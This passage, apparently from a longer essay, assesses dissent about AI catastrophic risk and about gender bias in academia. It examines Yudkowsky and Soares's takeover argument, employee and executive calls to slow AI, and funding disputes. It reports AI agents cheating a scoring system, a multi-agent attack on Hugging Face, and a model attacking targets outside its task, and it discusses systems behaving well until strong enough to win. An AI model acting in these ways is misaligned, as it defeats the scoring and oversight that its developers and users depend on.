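Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation, and Soares is its president. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*, mean the title literally. Their argument has four steps:

1. Developers do not write an AI system's aims. They train it until it behaves well, and nobody can choose or check exactly what it ends up pursuing.
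2. A superhuman system would therefore probably pursue something other than human welfare, and people would be in its way.
3. It would win the resulting conflict as easily as a chess program beats the best human players.
4. Nobody would get a second attempt, because the first failure with such a system would kill everyone.

The first step relies partly on a comparison with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but people still invented contraception, so a process that selects for one thing can produce a mind that wants something else. The fourth step relies on a comparison with space missions, which Adler explains in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Engineers can only approximate the conditions on Mars until a spacecraft arrives there, and this may be why the Mars Polar Lander crashed. But they know how to steer a rocket, and they can pay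 for another.

AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) presents losing control as the *default* outcome of building superhuman AI. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore deny that developers can keep using roughly their present methods and survive. Whether developers can do so is an open question, and denying it contradicts no warranted conclusion.

#### The strongest replies

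According to Lawfare, the thesis depends on three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares have not settled: how hard it is to give an AI the right aims, whether an AI with the wrong aims would defeat humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system.

The last question is the most important. Developers will build many weaker systems first and can learn from their failures, as people did after surviving the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that the lessons may not carry over, since a system too weak to win a conflict has a reason to behave well until it is stronger. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how closely the last harmless system will resemble the first deadly one. People will get many chances to correct their methods if ability rises gradually, but only one if it jumps suddenly.

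The comparison with evolution is also weaker than it looks. Unlike evolution, developers have a purpose, and they choose what to train on, check the results and try again. Still, OpenAI's developers were doing all of this when their agents tried to cheat the scoring system, so checking doesn't guarantee that a system will behave as intended.

Transformer's *Book Review* objects that Yudkowsky and Soares cannot explain why people let monkeys survive, although getting rid of them might serve human aims better. This is a fair objection to the claim that *everyone* dies. It is less reassuring about whether humans would keep control, because monkeys have no say in what happens to their forests.

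#### How confident they are

Yudkowsky and Soares are far more confident of disaster than the experts in any of the surveys. In a comment quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Soares says some experts put the chance of AI destroying civilisation at 2 to 20 per cent, while others put it above 90 per cent. The book's title fits the second group's view. The median researcher in the AI Impacts survey said 10 per cent. Some of that gap could exist because some researchers doubt that anyone will build superhuman AI. But the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave the same figure for a catastrophe even if progress is rapid.

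Suppose, following Lawfare's three questions, that everyone dies only if the right aims prove too hard to instil, the AI wins, and nothing beforehand prevents it. To reach 90 per cent overall, someone must give each of these a probability of 96 or 97 per cent, assuming the ones before it. Giving each 80 per cent produces a total of 51 per cent, and giving each 46 per cent produces about 10. Such sums can mislead, because splitting an argument into more steps always seems to make its conclusion less likely, and survival may also require several things to go right. But anyone who shares the confidence of the book's title has to be nearly certain about three questions on which experts disagree.

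The recommendation to stop needs much less certainty. Soares says that engineers would close a bridge immediately if experts disagreed about it in this way. The comparison understates the harm of a false alarm, because drivers can usually take another route, while a worldwide halt would delay medicines and require enforcement. Even so, a reader can reject the book's confidence and still support a halt. The case for a halt also depends on how much it would add to milder measures. If the danger is 10 per cent and careful testing would reduce it to 4, a halt that reduces it to 1 lowers the danger by only three percentage points more than testing.

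#### Whether the evidence meets shared standards

Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* describes Yudkowsky and Soares's book as "a daisy chain of thought experiments". Collier, in *More Was Possible*, finds it less coherent than the pair's earlier writing and thinks they leave some premises unexplained. These are good reasons to be unconvinced, but they don't show that Yudkowsky and Soares broke a rule. The book is plainly a popular argument with parables and an invented story, not a laboratory study. The academic literature hasn't settled the matter either. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, who examined 81 peer-reviewed papers, describe the plausibility of AI escaping human control as "highly contested".

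Yudkowsky has also made a bad forecast. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, recalls that Yudkowsky once said nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010", but adds that a serial doom-monger can still be right. The failed forecast is a reason to discount Yudkowsky's confidence, but it matters less for his argument, which others can examine without trusting him.

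A more serious problem is that the argument is very hard to refute in time. If good behaviour by weak systems proves nothing about strong ones, the only decisive test is to build a strong system, which might kill everybody. Partial tests are possible, however. If training fails to instil the right aims, more capable models should not become reliably better behaved. The UK AI Security Institute's simulations fit this prediction, since GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its task far more often than the older GPT-5.6 Sol. But this compares only two models, Astra's cyber safeguards were switched off, and Astra may simply have been better at attacking. A long series of models that misbehaved less as they grew more capable would count against Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, and they should say how much.

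#### Who would pay

If Yudkowsky and Soares are wrong and governments adopt a long pause on their advice, the public would bear much of the harm, especially patients and people in poorer countries. Everyone would die if they are right and governments ignore them. Yudkowsky and Soares gain readers and influence from a frightening thesis, but no product's sales depend on people believing it.

### A billion dollars from a few donors

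The book reached eighth place on Apple's non-fiction list, according to Mowshowitz's *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so readers have paid for some of its reach. But MIRI works in a field that depends heavily on philanthropy. David Sacks based his complaint about propaganda on Nirit Weiss-Blatt's estimate that a few donors have put more than $1 billion into studying or reducing existential risk from AI. She names the donors as Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, Jaan Tallinn of Skype, Vitalik Buterin of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the exchange FTX. Roytburg reports that she concludes the hundreds of groups on her map are a top-down movement.

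Open Philanthropy, Moskovitz's organisation, said it supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on managing the risks. Matthew Adelstein, the student who writes about effective altruism, replied that the groups on the map range from university laboratories to blogs, and that their similar language does not prove they coordinate.

Funding is not evidence of whether a view is true, though it can explain why people hear the view often. A donor who is worried about extinction will tend to fund people who share that worry, just as a cancer charity funds people who want to cure cancer. And $1 billion is not a large sum by the industry's standards. O'Sullivan's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* reports that Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Microsoft was buying a share of a business, however, rather than paying people to argue for a view.

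The money does affect how we should count opinions. If one donor supports twenty groups and all twenty publish warnings, we have learned less than we would from twenty groups with separate funding. In Miller's terms, shared funding weakens the social diversity that makes agreement a sign of knowledge. O'Sullivan makes a related complaint that young researchers see where the money and prestige are and choose to study superintelligence instead of present harms. If so, grants could bias a whole field even if every study in it was sound. One way to check would be to see whether AI researchers who have never taken such grants estimate the danger to be much lower than those who have.

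Some donors also have a financial interest in AI. Karpf (2026) says in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the people who would pay for independent safety evaluators are "deeply invested in Anthropic". Investors in Anthropic would lose heavily if governments adopted Yudkowsky and Soares's proposal, so greed is a poor explanation for supporting the book's view and a better one for supporting milder rules that Anthropic could easily satisfy.

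### What the book's side has done to research

Reviewers have spent time on the book, but they chose to write about it. Michael Mann, by contrast, had to consult a lawyer because a congressman demanded his records. A researcher who thinks the book is nonsense can ignore it and get on with other work.

The older ideas behind the book have also helped research. O'Sullivan, a severe critic, compares the early writing on superintelligence to medieval theology because it was so detached from real systems. But he accepts that it clarified questions about control and long-term risk that later informed more practical work on policy and safety.

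His example supports him more than he seems to intend. He complains that Britain set up a Frontier AI Taskforce to concentrate on extreme, hypothetical risks, and that some of its members had links to effective altruism. The taskforce became part of what is now the AI Security Institute, which ran the simulations with Astra, and those results are part of the evidence that agents exceed their instructions. A concern that most officials once thought far-fetched therefore led to useful measurements of existing systems, although other people might have made the same measurements for ordinary security reasons.

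*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is therefore legitimate dissent, stated with much more confidence than its evidence supports. It would look worse if donors or institutes that hold the same view had refused money or jobs to researchers because their results were reassuring, since that kind of pressure makes people change what they report.

### Warnings from inside the companies

On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They said that AI may soon automate AI research and speed up progress until people can no longer understand or control the resulting systems, and that competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development, but did not ask anyone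 to slow down yet.

The letter had 1,134 signatures that day, 267 of them anonymous, according to akrolsmir's copy of the list, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Willison reports that the number later reached 1,324. Mowshowitz quotes a count, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, in which 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google's. Most employees did not sign, perhaps because they disagreed, were too busy or disliked open letters.

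In September, Amodei (2026) went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should slow the improvement of AI now while continuing to train models. One reason he gives is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer because it increasingly helps to build its successors. The other is that the Hugging Face attack showed that a group of agents can pursue a goal fanatically against targets nobody gave them. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over the internet with a *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

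He proposes that each company give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and that governments then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because studying the dangers of that year's models would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks an extra year or two would be useful now, because researchers can learn a great deal from today's models. His position is almost the opposite of Yudkowsky and Soares's view that the decisive test comes only once.

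Amodei and the employees who signed the letter deny that present safeguards and institutions are good enough for what is coming. There is only weak evidence that these are good enough, so Amodei and the employees are not dissenting from a warranted claim. Soares thinks the letter is much too mild, and says its opening sentence, that a better future is "not guaranteed", is a feeble way to describe a serious chance of destroying civilisation.

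The evidence is harder for outsiders to judge. METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack, but claims about how fast AI is automating research come largely from the companies' own records. Amodei's botnet forecast is an extrapolation, and the essay includes no calculation to support it, but it is at least specific enough to check. If no model has come close to the ability he describes by September 2027, he will have been wrong about the speed, and readers should trust his next deadline less.

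### Whether the companies profit from fear

Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, published by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, makes the case against warnings like these. Tobacco companies asked for more research into a harm that already existed, but AI companies, he argues, talk about future catastrophes so that present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes seem small and only the companies seem able to manage the technology. In March 2023 Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, and none of them observed it. That September the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the warnings about extinction and then praised the voluntary rules companies had designed in the United States. Some months later, Kayser-Bril says, she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act.

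O'Sullivan makes a similar charge in the magazine *Noema*, arguing that executives who warn about superintelligence present themselves as reluctant guardians, a role that conveniently requires enormous investment and little regulation. The computer scientist Cal Newport calls the practice "doom trolling". In *Dear AI Companies*, he imagines Ford announcing that its trucks may burst into flames but that it can do nothing about this while less careful manufacturers exist. He concludes that AI companies should stop building AI if they believe their warnings and stop frightening people if they don't.

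Newport leaves out the important possibility that someone may sincerely believe AI is dangerous but also believe that stopping unilaterally would prevent very little of the harm, because rivals would build it anyway. The employees say this in their letter. The belief is suspiciously convenient, since every company in a race can use it to excuse itself, but asking the government to restrain all of them at once is a reasonable response to it.

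Kayser-Bril's sequence of events doesn't show that the warnings weakened the law. Companies also lobbied directly against the costs of the AI Act, which would explain the change even if no one had talked about extinction. He thinks executives more likely noticed how well the story worked than planned it in secret. He has no records comparable to those of the tobacco companies' meeting at the Plaza Hotel.

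#### Costs to the companies

Most industries play down their dangers because fear makes customers buy less and legislators pass laws. Kayser-Bril points out that even the nuclear industry always played down its dangers. His comparison shows how unusual it is for AI companies to frighten people, but it also suggests that doing so is a risky way to sell things.

The warnings seem to encourage legislators. In September 2026 the lead lawmakers behind three state laws on advanced AI published a letter calling on the companies to work together to prevent a catastrophe (New York State Assembly, 2026). They cited reports, some from the developers themselves, of agents hacking companies and trying to trick people into installing malicious software. However, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Donald Trump and the Chinese authorities rejected Amodei's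 plan. If the plan was meant to win the favour of governments, it was initially unsuccessful with these two.

Fear can also attract investors, because a machine that could take over the internet sounds extremely valuable. Karpf notes that when Amodei published his essay, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Nobody has separated the sales gained because of warnings from those lost because of them, so we can't infer from profits alone why executives issue warnings.

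#### What they believed earlier

Some executives expressed these fears before they had anything to sell. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that he was working on AI's risks in 2016, long before Anthropic existed, and links to a paper from that year. Sam Altman wrote on his blog in February 2015, months before OpenAI was founded, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. By late 2023 he was saying that he did not think everyone would go extinct. If fear were the best way to sell AI, we would expect his warnings to have become more alarming as OpenAI grew. He may have been cynical both times, using fear to recruit and then reassurance to sell, but that would still mean the larger company did not need fear.

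The employees' sincerity is easier to believe. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, O'Callahan (2026) writes that he signed because he agreed with the statement, and that he believes everyone he knows who signed it is sincere. This is weak evidence because he is vouching for acquaintances. The 267 anonymous signatures are slightly better evidence, since people who hide their names gain no public credit. However, Axios reports in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that, according to Altman, OpenAI helped shape the letter's language, so the letter was not a rebellion.

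#### Companies that say the opposite

The heads of two of the richest AI companies have not joined in the talk of extinction, which suggests that such talk doesn't help every AI company. On the day Meta's chief scientist signed the letter, Mark Zuckerberg complained that the other laboratories' discussion of AI was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Jensen Huang of Nvidia has said the technology never worried him.

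This is a good answer to the claim that the whole industry uses fear as a strategy, but a poor defence of any one company. Nvidia sells chips across the industry and Meta has released open models, so both have reasons to want few restrictions. Anthropic presents itself as the careful developer, so it may gain when people care about safety.

Karpf's version of the charge is the most convincing because it doesn't assume anyone is lying. He believes Amodei means what he says, but argues that every proposal also benefits Anthropic. The company already does much of the testing it wants the law to require of its competitors. Amodei writes that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A rule that slows everyone equally benefits whoever is ahead, and Karpf thinks that is now Anthropic. If the danger proved imaginary, smaller rivals and patients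 waiting for treatments would bear much of the harm from such a rule.

Karpf also doubts that the evaluators could stay independent. Banks accept supervisors in their offices because the government makes them. He expects an evaluator who sits beside Anthropic's staff, does similar work and earns a fifth as much to eventually apply for a job there. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose the fraud at Enron. Amodei partly answers this in his second essay, from November, saying that evaluators have started work at Anthropic and proposing legislation that would include evaluators, audits and speed limits on AI that improves itself. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei also opposes broad *preemption*, a federal law that overrides the states' own rules. A company that wanted only weak rules would normally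 welcome preemption. But who pays the evaluators and who can dismiss them matter more than anything in either essay.

### Attention to present harms

The distraction objection is about the effect on other people's attention, so it could be true even if every warning was sincere. O'Sullivan says that warehouse workers under algorithmic surveillance and the people who filter violent material for AI companies are overlooked when everyone discusses extinction. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), also writing for AlgorithmWatch, hold a milder position than Kayser-Bril. They take long-term risks seriously but think superintelligence gets too much attention while existing models already need governing.

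Experiments offer some evidence against the objection. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi report three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, who saw news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants remained more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

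This is good evidence that ordinary readers can worry about both. It is weaker evidence about legislators, who have limited time, or funders, who have to divide a budget. O'Sullivan points to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which mentioned discrimination and workers' rights but placed its strongest obligations on developers of very large models. The order shows what the government put first, but not what it would have done for workers if nobody had mentioned extinction. O'Sullivan also acknowledges that the European AI Act tries to regulate present harms.

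The objection has also weakened as the dangers have become less hypothetical. In 2023 a warning about uncontrollable AI was almost entirely about the future. By September 2026 Hugging Face had suffered an attack, and the state lawmakers were responding to incidents that had already happened. The objection is still fair against people who mention present harms only to dismiss them.

Nobody has shown that the warnings reduced research on discrimination or surveillance, but they have helped outside evaluators get into at least one company, where the evaluators may learn things the public could not otherwise find out. The employees' letter and Amodei's essays are legitimate dissent, and deserve more weight as testimony about the danger than as advice about which rules to adopt. If internal records showed that executives warned the public about the danger while privately thinking it negligible,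 the executives' dissent would be illegitimate, but that of employees who believed what they signed would not.

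## Checking whether both sides were judged alike

None of the AI dissenters, whether sceptics or pessimists, clearly met Biddle and Leuschner's four conditions. This doesn't show that the test is even-handed, because the pessimists could not have met the conditions however bad their evidence was. A test that can count against only one side is unfair, and rewriting it may fix that. But a judge can also apply a neutral test unfairly, by being stricter with opponents than with friends, and rewriting the test does not prevent this.

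### Tests that can condemn only one side

The gap in Biddle and Leuschner's account comes from their narrow definitions of the two kinds of risk. If the hypothesis is that something is dangerous, producer risks include only false alarms that hurt companies, and public risks include only missed dangers that hurt everyone else. Neither category includes false alarms that hurt the public. For example, if an unnecessary pause in AI development delayed a cure, the deaths of patients waiting for it would not count as either kind of risk.

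One reason to concentrate on producers is that few patients' groups have anything like industry's power to distort research, so a test aimed at industry should catch most of the harm.

This works for tobacco, where the large companies all wanted the same answer, but less well for AI, where some of the companies issue the warnings themselves. Suppose a leading developer published a badly designed study that exaggerated how much open models help criminals, and governments responded by restricting open models. The developer would have the kind of power over research that Biddle and Leuschner worry about, and it would gain from the false alarm because its rivals would lose their products. But the study could not meet the third condition because it errs towards finding danger, whereas an equally bad study that played down the dangers of the developer's own model could meet it.

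The defence therefore depends on producers wanting reassurance, which they do only in some industries. Biddle and Leuschner could accept this with little change to their position, since they claim only that their conditions pick out harmful dissent given how society organises science and industry today.

One could rewrite the third condition to require that the research protect the people behind it from the consequences of one error by raising the chance of another that would hurt other people. The first condition would then be that acting on the dissenters' view would do severe harm if they were wrong. This version would cover both of the developer's bad studies as well as the tobacco companies. It would also be harder to use, because almost everyone behind a piece of research stands to gain something from it, even if only readers. The verdict would therefore depend mostly on the second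 condition, that the research broke a shared standard.

Miller's fairness condition does not mention producers and can count against either side, but the result depends on what the judge thinks is fair. Two judges could honestly apply the condition to a call for a long pause and reach opposite verdicts if one counts future generations and the other counts only people alive today.

Miller's tie-breaker is to follow whichever view is more likely to rest on knowledge. This doesn't help when neither view does, as in the dispute over whether catastrophe is likely unless AI development stops, since nobody is yet in a position to know. The tie-breaker is therefore least useful in open disputes, where a judge's own opinions can most easily influence the verdict.

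His condition about evidential thresholds is better balanced. It rules out both the sceptic who will believe in the danger only after a catastrophe and the pessimist who counts misbehaviour by today's models as evidence of danger and their good behaviour as evidence that they are hiding something.

The two factors in *On epistemically detrimental dissent*, skewed science and effective public dissemination, also apply to both sides. A bestselling book and a presidential adviser's post on X can each reach a large audience. But the two sides have to agree on what counts as skewed, and often they won't. When a field has no agreed convention, as with METR's scoring of models that cheat, each side can call the other's choice of figure skewed.

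The table compares the accounts when the disputed claim is that AI is dangerous.

| Account | Can it count against a sceptic? | Can it count against a pessimist? | What the judge must settle first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biddle and Leuschner's four conditions | Yes | No, because alarm does not spare producers at the public's expense | Whether the research broke a shared standard |
| Miller's three conditions | Yes | Yes | What a fair distribution of risk is, and whether either side has knowledge |
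| Skewed science and effective public dissemination | Yes | Yes | Which research is skewed |
| Longino's norms with Rolin's fair share of answering | Yes | Yes | Whether a reply adds anything to the argument |

### The dispute about gender bias in universities

Leuschner and Fernández Pinto (2021) also apply the criteria to another politically divided field in *How Dissent on Gender Bias in Academia Affects Science and Society*, which compares climate denial with research that disputes claims of bias against women in universities. They focus on the psychologists Stephen Ceci and Wendy Williams, who they say draw conclusions that the evidence does not support and ignore fundamental objections to their methods. They argue that this dissent worsens biases in society and contributes to a growing number of attacks on researchers, and so harms both knowledge and society.

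In the best-known of the disputed studies, an experiment published in 2015, Williams and Ceci asked 871 academics to assess imaginary applicants for tenure-track posts, which can lead to a permanent job. The academics preferred women to identically qualified men by two to one, except for male economists, who had no preference. The Other Sociologist's *The Myth About Women in Science?* (2015) objected that the study's conclusions did not match its design. Leuschner and Fernández Pinto call using only top-qualified candidates a poor choice of method. This worry is reasonable, because bias might matter most when it is unclear how good the candidates are.

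The psychologists answered in *Are Claims of Fairness Toward Women in the Academy “Manufactured”?* (Ceci and Williams, 2024). They had surveyed 279 academics about their most recent search, and the median rating of the shortlisted candidates' competence was 9 out of 10. This suggests the experiment represented the last stage of hiring realistically. The ratings don't show who failed to reach the shortlist, and Ceci and Williams accept that candidates for junior jobs, such as laboratory manager, are not always so clearly excellent.

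#### Whether there was a warranted conclusion

Ceci and Williams also object to the comparison with climate change, because about 97 per cent of actively publishing climate scientists agree that humans are warming the planet, and there is no comparable consensus that bias against women pervades universities. If they are right, there was no warranted conclusion for their work to obstruct.

"Gender bias in academia" covers several claims, much as "AI risk" does, and Ceci and Williams (2026) accept some of them and reject others. They spent five years reviewing research from 2000 to 2020 with Shulamit Kahn of Boston University, who had disagreed with them. *Organized Dogmatism Controls the Message about Gender Bias in the Academy* reports that the three found women did as well as men in grants, journal acceptances and recommendation letters, and better in tenure-track hiring. They did find bias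 against women in teaching ratings and pay, but the pay gap was 3.6 per cent after they adjusted for factors such as rank and age, compared with the often-quoted 18 per cent.

On hiring, they list seven published experiments in which academics rated identical CVs or descriptions under a man's or a woman's name. In six, the academics favoured the woman, and three of those six appeared before 2021. Real hiring data show the same pattern. In American data on biology from 2010, women made up 26 per cent of applicants but received 34 per cent of the offers.

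The real hiring data are less conclusive than they look, because women who apply may be stronger on average than men who apply. In North American computer science, women applied for 6 posts each and men for 25, so the women may have chosen posts that suited them better. People rating imaginary CVs may also guess what the researchers are studying and give the answer they think is respectable. Still, there is too much contrary evidence to treat bias against women in tenure-track hiring as settled, so it is legitimate dissent to deny that such bias exists, whatever one thinks of the 2015 experiment.

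#### Who would bear the errors

The third and fourth conditions fit this dispute badly because nobody is selling a product that may be dangerous. One could treat universities as the producers, since they would pay for unnecessary reforms, but either error could hurt women. Women go on suffering from bias if people wrongly deny it, and may avoid scientific careers for no good reason if people wrongly assert it. The Association for Psychological Science's *Exploring Gender Bias in Six Key Domains of Academic Science* attributes the second worry to Ceci, Kahn and Williams.

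In *Keith's Conundrums*, a column for the humanist group Centre for Inquiry Canada, Keith Douglas (2021) points out that the fourth condition is easy to manipulate because it depends on how we divide people into groups. If the affected party is "humanity", nobody else is left to bear the other risk. If we divide people finely enough, the two risks always fall on different parties. Someone judging the gender dispute could say that both errors fall on women, or that one falls on women already in science and the other on students choosing a career. The same choice arises with AI, where a pause could hurt people who are patients now and help children in the future.

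#### Attacks on researchers

Leuschner and Fernández Pinto's claim about attacks is the closest parallel to the argument about climate science. They cite 50 cases of targeted harassment collected by the American Association of University Professors. Harassment of academics is a real problem, but blaming it on dissent about gender bias requires showing that the attackers relied on that dissent. In the climate case, by contrast, Barton's letter to Mann cited an article about McIntyre's work.

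Critics of the majority view also report attacks. Ceci and Williams emailed 40 active gender researchers, and 18 of the 21 who replied described being threatened or harassed because their findings went against claims of bias. Some were thinking of leaving the subject and discouraged their students from entering it. Ceci and Williams call the survey informal and non-scientific, and people with bad experiences were probably more likely to reply. But fear of studying a topic harms research whether dissenters or the majority cause it, and anyone who accepts two colleagues' remarks as evidence that sceptics frightened climate scientists should take these replies at least as seriously.

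### Checks on the judge

The gender dispute also shows why judges need to examine their own conduct. Four simple checks can be run before or during any judgement.

**It helps to write down in advance what would count as a breach.** Keith Douglas observes that bad research comes in degrees, from a missing label on one graph to the claim that sugar water cures AIDS. A judge who decides where to draw the line after reading the studies can draw it so that a friend's work passes and an opponent's fails. Before reading trials of AI in biology laboratories, for example, a judge could decide that changing the main outcome after seeing the results is a serious breach and that a small sample is only a weakness.

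**A judge should declare their own stake**, even if it isn't financial. In the paper defending their earlier studies, Ceci and Williams declare no financial or non-financial interests, although they clearly had their reputations to protect. Leuschner, on the other side, helped to invent the conditions and has an interest in showing that they are widely useful. In a dispute about AI, a judge should mention a job at a developer or a grant from a donor, and also any published prediction that would embarrass them if one side won.

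**Evidence from allies should meet the same standard.** A critic of the 2015 experiment should look just as hard at studies that found bias against women. One of the most famous, from 2012, found that science academics favoured male students. Unsafe Science's *REVERSAL*, a post by one of the researchers who repeated that study, reports three larger experiments with nearly identical methods that all found bias against men. Those researchers' work deserves the same scrutiny. In disputes about AI, someone who says two case studies are too few to show that agents cannot do research should also say two models are too few to show that misbehaviour grows with ability.

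**Restating the hypothesis as its negation** shows how far a verdict depends on where the judge started. In the trial of novices doing laboratory biology, the interval for AI's effect ran from 0.74 to 2.62 times the chance of success without it. That interval includes both 1 and 1.5, so a judge who starts by assuming that AI makes no difference and one who starts by assuming that it makes success 1.5 times as likely would both see no reason to change their minds, and neither could accuse the other of defying the evidence.

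But restating the hypothesis does not fix Biddle and Leuschner's test. If the hypothesis is that present safeguards are good enough, the pessimist becomes the dissenter, and wrongly rejecting the hypothesis could do severe harm by causing an unnecessary ban. The first condition can then apply to the pessimist, but the third still cannot.

### Exchanging the names and funders

A fifth check takes more work and uses the method of the experiments with identical CVs. In most of them, one group rates the CV with a woman's name and another group rates the same CV with a man's. A judge can similarly swap the names and funders in an argument and see whether the verdict changes. Showing the two versions to different colleagues is better, because someone who knows the purpose of the check can easily give consistent answers.

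Two arguments about money and AI are useful to compare because they rely on the same inference. David Sacks argued that a few billionaires had paid for Americans' distrust of AI. The "regulatory capture" study argued that AI companies had shaped public policy to serve their own interests. In both, the critic infers that a view succeeded because an interested party promoted it.

Sacks's argument comes first. Suppose a critic of the industry had posted that companies spent $1 billion to make people like AI, and had cited as proof that people in one country were far more hopeful about AI than people in another. This argument would fail because the two countries would differ in many other ways, though someone who distrusts AI companies might be tempted to accept it. Sacks's evidence had the same problem, so the argument fails whichever side makes it.

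Suppose researchers searched 100 news stories about AI safety charities and found that the charities' most common tactic was to shape the discussion by warning of disaster, and that a government then passed a strict law. If the researchers concluded that the charities had captured the government, supporters of the law would object that it might have passed anyway. AI companies can fairly make the same objection when they are accused of capturing a government.

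Swapping the two sides changes one judgement, which is how much weight to give timing. Europe weakened its rules after companies complained, and Sacks points out that Americans distrust AI after donors spent heavily on warnings. The timing should count for little in either case until somebody finds evidence of an effect, though it is easy to hold the first case against the companies and dismiss the second.

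Some differences remain after the exchange. Other researchers can repeat the capture researchers' search of news stories, while Sacks relied on a poll that did not measure the donors' influence. The companies stood to save money if one particular law changed, so investigators know which correspondence to ask for. The capture researchers' study is better evidence that companies tried to influence policy than the poll is that donors changed anyone's mind, but neither shows that the effort worked.

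Names sometimes matter. After Judge Kessler's findings, it would have been foolish to read a tobacco company's next study without considering who wrote it. The assessor should therefore restore the names at the end and say what they add, such as a record of deception or access to models that outsiders cannot test. A name should not change the verdict if the assessor can't say what it adds.

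## Choosing a response to harmful dissent

Someone who has concluded that dissent impedes research still has to decide whether responding would do less harm than leaving it alone. The formula for acting on a danger applies here too. A false alarm means acting against a useful critic, and a missed danger means tolerating a harmful one. If silencing a useful critic would do four times as much harm as tolerating a harmful one, we should be at least 80 per cent sure that a critic is harmful before silencing them. If naming a useful critic's funder would do a tenth as much harm as tolerating a harmful critic, being about 9 per cent sure is enough to name the funder. The response also has to work. A journal that rejects a bad paper prevents little harm if a newspaper prints the same claim the next day.

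### Five possible responses

The table lists the main responses from the mildest to the most severe.

| Response | Purpose | Main cost | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer once and refer back to the answer | Save researchers from writing the same reply repeatedly | The old answer may not fit a new version of the objection | Researchers cite the answer against points it does not cover |
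| Disclose interests | Tell readers when to look for confirmation from people without the same stake | Readers may dismiss good work because of who paid for it | People argue about the funding and never about the methods |
| Decline to engage | Save time and deny a weak claim publicity | Onlookers hear only the dissenter | The claim gains support, or nobody runs a cheap test that could settle it |
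| Withhold funding or a platform | Keep scarce money and space for better work | Useful critics lose their work, and others learn to keep quiet | Dissenters break rules that nobody enforces against their colleagues |
| Suppress | Keep a dangerous falsehood out of circulation | Mistakes in the consensus become much harder to find | Editors reject new evidence because of its conclusion |

A standing answer works best if it is public, dated and easy to correct. Critics can then do their share of the work, as Rolin's account requires, by saying which part of the answer is wrong.

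Everyone should disclose competing interests. *Science, Policy, and the Transparency of Values* recounts a dispute about endocrine disrupters, chemicals that interfere with hormones. Two scientists, Grandjean and Ozonoff, criticised an editorial on the subject for leaving out a conflict-of-interest disclosure, and argued that authors who hide competing interests break the trust between scientists, publishers and the public. Their complaint would be fair even if every claim in the editorial were true.

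Declining to engage is riskier when a claim is easy to test. *Suppression and dissent in science* (Delborne, 2016) describes the hypothesis that a contaminated polio vaccine, given to a million people in central Africa between 1957 and 1960, started the AIDS epidemic. Brian Martin, who studies the suppression of dissent, argued in 1996 that scientists demanded much stronger evidence for this hypothesis than for the orthodox theory and had not tested stored samples of the vaccine. Laboratories tested samples in 2000 and 2001 and found no trace of the virus, which answered the hypothesis far better than ignoring it would have.

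Institutions can withhold money or promotion while appearing only to enforce their rules. David Lewis, a scientist at the US Environmental Protection Agency, published research questioning the safety of spreading sewage sludge on land. Delborne reports that the sludge industry pressed the agency to stop funding him, and that the agency denied him a promotion after applying ethics rules to the print size of a disclaimer. The US Department of Labor found this discriminatory and unlawful. Martin suggests applying a *double standard test* to such cases by asking whether an institution treats a dissenter differently from colleagues with similar records. The test does not show whether the dissenter is right. Scientists have also held research on the paranormal to double standards, and it may be reasonable to want stronger evidence for a claim that would overturn much of what we know.

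People can lose a platform much less formally. The organisers who expelled Siegel from the email list called the expulsion a "dictatorial (but perhaps benevolent) decision".

The South African Medical Journal went further in 2003, announcing that it would no longer publish certain dissenting views on AIDS, including denials that HIV causes it. According to Coates, in *Does it Harm Science to Suppress Dissenting Evidence?*, the journal accepted that dissent is usually good, but argued that so much evidence already existed that printing and refuting the denials only took resources away from fighting the epidemic. This was a mild kind of suppression, since the deniers could still publish elsewhere, but it meant the journal would reject a paper for its conclusion, however good the paper was.

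### The case against targeting dissent

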